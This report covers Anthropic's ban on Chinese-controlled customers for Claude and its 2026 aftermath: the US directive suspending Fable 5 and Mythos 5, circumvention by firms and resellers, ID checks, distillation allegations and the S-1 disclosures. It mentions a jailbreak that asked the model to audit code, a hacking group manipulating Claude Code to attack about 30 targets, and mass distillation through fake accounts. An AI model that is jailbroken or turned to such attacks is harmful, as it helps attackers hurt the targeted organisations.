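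OpenAI's and Google's customers included subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents. All three parent companies were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The sales were legal because US rules did not bar American developers from providing AI services to those subsidiaries. The news revived a debate in Washington about whether the government should restrict AI models as it restricts advanced chips.

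Microsoft's position is harder to establish. It sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, under its own terms, and has made no public statement as clear as those from OpenAI and Google. Chhabra told the Senate that no other leading developer barred Chinese-owned companies abroad, but he worked for a competitor and may not have counted Microsoft as a leading developer.

OpenAI tightened its rules in a different way, announcing on 21 October 2026 that services giving other people direct access to its models would need its review and approval from 20 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), the requirement covers model routers and AI gateways, which pass users' requests on to models from one or more developers. Operators must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. The requirement does not cover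 apps that only use a model for their own features, though OpenAI's other policies still apply to them.

This requirement depends on what a service does, regardless of who owns it. As reported, an American router would have to apply for approval, and OpenAI could approve a router with a Chinese parent. The requirement could still make access from China harder, because OpenAI can now refuse to work with a router that resells to anyone and so hides the final user from it.

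Anthropic's rivals share its concern about distillation. In April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect attempts to distil their models in breach of their terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This approach targets suspicious conduct and does not restrict other Chinese-owned customers. Amodei hoped competitors would copy a responsible practice, but so far they have not adopted the ownership test.

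### The US government's June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude, a move that had little to do with Anthropic's rule. On 9 June Anthropic had released two models with similar technical foundations. Fable 5 went to the public with additional safety restrictions, and Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

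Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Chow described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models.

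The letter cited national security powers but did not explain the specific concern, so most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which was fighting the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

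The government had some reason to take a jailbreak seriously, because Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards. Without the government's evidence, it is impossible to judge whether this jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

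CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic still switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, and said this was the only way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality, including that of each business customer's employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls on access by nationality.

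The models came back in stages. After about two weeks, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to specified federal agencies and companies, while Fable 5 remained unavailable, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. At the same time, Anthropic joined Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in proposing a common framework for scoring the severity of jailbreaks.

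The government's new caution also affected OpenAI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*, the company at first limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the Trump administration had approved, and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

### How the directive differs from the ownership rule

| | Ownership rule | June 2026 directive |
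|---|---|---|
| Author | Anthropic | US Commerce Department |
| Legal force | A term in Anthropic's contracts with customers | A government order binding on Anthropic |
| People covered | Companies under control from unsupported regions | All foreign nationals, wherever they live or work |
| Models covered | All Claude models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

One of the two restrictions often barred people whom the other allowed. A French engineer at a French bank could use Claude under Anthropic's ownership rule, but the directive barred her from Fable 5. The directive did not apply to US citizens, so it exempted an American working in California for a ByteDance subsidiary, but Anthropic's rule barred the employer. Anthropic could have dropped its own rule at any time, but it had to obey the directive, which it called a mistake.

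Chinese developers used the directive to advertise their models, as they had done with the ownership rule nine months earlier. Zhipu announced that it would release its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that advanced AI should not "be withdrawn at any time". A user who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever its maker or a government later decides. In a newspaper column about the directive, *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) predicted that most foreigners who lost access to the best American models would switch to cheaper Chinese ones that were good enough.

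Usage figures give this prediction some support. OpenRouter, an American service that lets programmers switch among more than 400 models, measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that use of Chinese models on the service reached 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, and links the jump to companies' fear of losing access without warning. But Chinese models had already overtaken American ones there several times since February, so the directive can explain only part of the rise. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly engineers who can easily switch models, which would be much harder for a bank or hospital with Claude built into its systems.

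## Has the rule kept Chinese-controlled companies away from Claude?

The rule has not kept all of them away. In July 2026, ten months after Anthropic announced it, the Financial Times reported that some of China's largest technology companies had found ways to keep using Claude. The rule's success could be judged by whether the barred companies lost access, whether Chinese laboratories stopped distilling Claude, or whether Chinese AI development slowed. The evidence is strongest on access, and almost no evidence connects the rule to the pace of Chinese development.

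### Access after September 2025

The rule had some effect on open commercial use. For example, ByteDance removed Claude from its programming tool Trae. But ByteDance's own engineers seem to have kept using Claude. Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude* (2026) cited the Financial Times' finding that ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions. Ant, a Chinese payments group affiliated with Alibaba, gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. Other companies had foreign subsidiaries that got Claude through cloud providers, including Microsoft.

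The Ant case is the clearest evidence that the ownership rule failed in practice, because Anthropic wrote the rule to stop that kind of arrangement. Even if Anthropic checked the ownership of every corporate customer, it could still miss the subscriptions that ByteDance reimburses, because individuals buy them with their own money.

According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, these practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms of service but not US or Chinese law. So Anthropic could close the accounts, but the companies did not risk a government penalty. The press accounts of the findings include no reply from Ant or ByteDance. They also don't give the number of employees involved, so it is unclear how much of the companies' earlier use continued.

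Individuals in China also kept using Claude. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reported that Claude Code had become popular with Chinese programmers despite the restrictions. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported rapid growth in a market where brokers resell access to Chinese users. Most of this trade would also have broken the older location rule. It suggests that Anthropic's barriers are hard enough to get past that people pay for help, but that these people still get access.

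### Anthropic's countermeasures

Anthropic responded to the July report by repeating that it bans access from China and sales to Chinese-controlled companies abroad. In the statement quoted in The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), it said it enforces the policy through "continuous, evolving detection systems" and works with its partners to find and ban accounts. The Financial Times' sources said the company had stepped up this work and was looking for technical signs that a user was in China and targeting "transfer stations", which relay requests from China through accounts held elsewhere.

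One of these measures backfired, at least in public. The hidden code in Claude Code that could flag users with links to China led Alibaba to ban the tool and the Chinese authorities to issue a security warning. Minxiao Chang's *Beyond Claude Code* (2026) reported that Chinese technology companies were rapidly adopting domestic alternatives such as Trae and Alibaba's Qoder. If Chinese companies used Claude less after July 2026, pressure from Beijing and from their own managers may therefore explain the drop just as well as Anthropic's enforcement.

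Anthropic has also sent mixed signals to Chinese customers. The News International reported in July that the company blocked payments from Chinese banks. But according to *Claude封号简史* (Yuan, 2026), a history of Claude account bans published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, by late October Claude's payment page offered UnionPay, China's main card network, and let customers choose China as their billing region. Claude also had an interface in simplified Chinese. The interface could be for Chinese speakers in places like Singapore, and UnionPay could be for customers with cards from banks outside mainland China. The billing option is harder to explain, because Anthropic does not sell in China.

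### Why ownership is hard to verify

Anthropic can check technical information about where each request to Claude came from, although users can disguise it, but the request doesn't show who owns the company that sent it. Finding that out requires tracing the shareholders through company registers, some of which are closed to the public, and checking again whenever shares change hands. Control without a majority stake is even harder to detect, because shareholders can agree privately on how to vote.

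The rule is also harder to enforce when Claude is sold through a cloud provider. The provider usually has the customer's contract and billing details, so it can ask about ownership more easily than Anthropic can, but it has less reason to do so. Microsoft, for example, can lawfully sell storage, computing power and OpenAI's models to a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group. To apply Anthropic's rule, it would have to run an extra check for one supplier's product, and it would lose a sale whenever a customer failed the check.

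If a reseller buys from the cloud provider, even the cloud provider may not know who the final customer is. The same is true when a software company builds Claude into a product it sells to other businesses.

Banks also have to trace their customers' owners to comply with US sanctions, and they spend heavily on it because the government can fine them for mistakes. A cloud provider that overlooks the Chinese parent of a Claude customer faces at most a dispute with Anthropic. According to Yuan, Anthropic has been tightening its reviews of corporate shareholdings, among other measures, so it does not rely entirely on customers' honesty.

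A bill in Congress could give companies a legal reason to find out who is behind an account, because it covers negligent as well as deliberate access. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the bill, the Remote Access Security Act from New York Republican Michael Lawler, was in committee. It would restrict foreign access to US technology through cloud services where the use could seriously threaten national security.

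### Identity checks and account closures

In April 2026 Anthropic began requiring some users to prove their identity with a photo of a government ID and a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, compared. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reported that a new privacy policy formalised the system from 8 July and covered free and paid consumer accounts. According to EconoTimes, unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can trigger a check.

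These checks are poorly suited to enforcing the ownership rule, because a passport shows a person's citizenship but not where they live, who employs them or who owns their employer. They are more useful against fake accounts and resellers, because they make it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts. But by late November people were selling ways to get past them, according to SecurityLab's *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026).

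At the end of October, users began to complain that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they submitted Russian documents. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) found such complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one came from a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the reason.

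Holders of Chinese passports reported mixed results in November. One subscriber said they passed the check with a Chinese passport but later lost access. Another said they passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November. EconoTimes reported that other users said they had verified with Chinese passports and were still using Claude.

Closing accounts because of nationality would go beyond Anthropic's published policy, which covers where people are, where their employer is registered and who controls that employer. Anthropic's help page on identity verification doesn't mention nationality either. The page lists four reasons Anthropic may ban an account after verification: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, other breaches of its terms, a user under 18, and creation of the account from an unsupported location.

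The last of these reasons could explain many of the complaints. A Russian who opened an account in Moscow and then moved to Auckland would have created it from an unsupported location, even though New Zealand is supported. Anthropic may also treat a Russian or Chinese passport as one sign among several that a user is in Russia or China. That would fit the mixed results for Chinese passports better than a ban on nationality would, but it would still cause mistakes, mostly for emigrants. The US directive of June 2026 was based on nationality, but the government lifted it months before these complaints.

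The reasons Anthropic gives for closing accounts don't always clarify matters. Yuan describes someone in mainland China who had used Claude for more than a year and expected to lose his account because of where he lived. Anthropic eventually closed it because its system judged him to be under 18.

It is also impossible to say how common these closures were. People who lose their accounts are much more likely to post about it than people who pass a check. By 12 November Anthropic had released no total for identity checks or for the closures connected with them, according to EconoTimes. Yuan reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts overall in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000, or about one in nine, succeeded. That is a fair number of mistakes among the people who appealed. But the total number of bans doesn't separate Chinese-controlled companies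 from spammers, fraudsters and children, so it is weak evidence about the ownership rule.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, according to Yuan. In June it accused operators linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, of distilling Claude through 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic made the second accusation in a letter to US senators. Press accounts place the Alibaba campaign in mid-June.

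| Accusation | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, DeepSeek and others | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| June 2026, operators linked to Alibaba | almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 1,150 |

The averages help explain why distillation is hard to spot. A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach a thousand exchanges in a few weeks, so a single account in either campaign might not have looked unusual. To detect the campaigns, Anthropic would have had to notice thousands of accounts acting together.

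The News International and Free Press Journal carried no reply from Alibaba. In September, China's commerce ministry rejected similar accusations from the US government as groundless. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's figures, because the evidence is in its own account records. Anthropic also had a political interest, since it was asking for better export controls on advanced AI at the time. Lawler told Fortune that the Alibaba case was exactly the danger his bill was meant to address.

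If the accusations are accurate, distillation continued on a large scale after the ownership rule took effect, but the rule may still have made a difference. The number of exchanges was higher in June than in February, but Anthropic may have become better at detecting them, or the second campaign may have been larger. The figures also include only the exchanges Anthropic detected.

The fraudulent accounts matter more for judging the rule, because a rule about parent companies can't stop a laboratory that opens thousands of accounts under false names and hides who its parent is. The rule could only have stopped a laboratory's foreign subsidiary from buying access under its own name. Laboratories may have turned to fake accounts because the rule blocked these purchases, in which case it made distillation more expensive and less reliable. This is plausible, but it can't be tested without comparable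 figures from before September 2025.

The number of exchanges also does not measure how much the Chinese models improved, because a few hundred thousand well-chosen answers to hard programming problems could help a developer more than millions of routine ones.

### What the share prospectus disclosed

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which US law requires a company to describe its risks to investors before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

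Yuan puts revenue for those months at about $33 billion, which would mean that rule-breakers accounted for between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion. This estimate covers violations of Anthropic's usage policies and commercial terms in general, so it includes customers who had nothing to do with China. Yuan considers it obvious that Chinese users contributed a considerable part of the amount, and they may have. The estimate also leaves out customers whose violations Anthropic never discovered, so it isn't an upper limit on Chinese revenue. For these reasons, it isn't comparable with the loss of a few hundred million dollars that Anthropic expected from the ownership rule in 2025.

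The estimate shows that Anthropic has a conflict of interest. The company earns money from customers who break its rules until it identifies them, and it warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of the filing's passages on China, reports that Anthropic also admitted its measures for complying with export controls had not always been effective and that third parties had got round them. Anthropic told investors that outsiders had tried to distil its models and would probably keep trying.

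In the filing, Anthropic repeated an earlier accusation against a Chinese state-supported hacking group. It said it had concluded in September 2025, the month it announced the ownership rule, that the group had manipulated Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Zhou points out that this is Anthropic's own account. If it is right, the group that most closely matched Anthropic's fears had gained access to Claude, and such hackers would be unlikely to apply for an account in the name of a Chinese-owned company.

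In other risk factors, Anthropic expects that the US government may one day restrict its dealings with customers linked to China, and that the Chinese government may limit the use of American models in return. A US law restricting those dealings would make part of the ownership rule a legal duty, and would presumably apply to OpenAI and Google as well. Anthropic also warned that some users may need government authorisation because of their nationality, even inside the United States. That would give it a reason to collect passport details, though nothing connects this warning with the account closures of October and November.

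### The gap between Chinese and American models

The best Chinese open-weight models remain close behind the best American ones. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public on 3 December. The gap varies by skill. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

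Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models. Anthropic has kept some of its strongest models for selected partners. When an American company delays a release, the public gap shrinks even if Chinese developers have made no extra progress. The gap between the best Chinese models and the best models inside American laboratories is probably larger than the public one.

A three-month gap shows that the ownership rule did not leave Chinese developers far behind, but it doesn't show whether they would have been closer if Anthropic had kept selling to Chinese-owned subsidiaries and nothing else had changed.

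Very little else stayed the same. US controls on chips changed during the period, and Chinese companies got round some of them by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad. Chinese laboratories could still learn from American models, because OpenAI and Google served Chinese-owned subsidiaries and, if Anthropic is right, fraudulent accounts still gave access to Claude. The laboratories also made advances of their own and could build on published research. Any of these could have changed the gap by a month or two, and one company's terms of sale probably couldn't be expected to change it by more than that.

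The rule may have both hindered and helped Chinese AI developers. Losing Claude would have deprived them of a good programming assistant and a source of training data, but the rule also sent customers to Zhipu, Moonshot and other Chinese suppliers, which could spend the extra revenue on better models. A small gap between Chinese models and the frontier is equally consistent with Anthropic's view that distillation keeps Chinese laboratories close and with its critics' view that those laboratories can manage without Claude.
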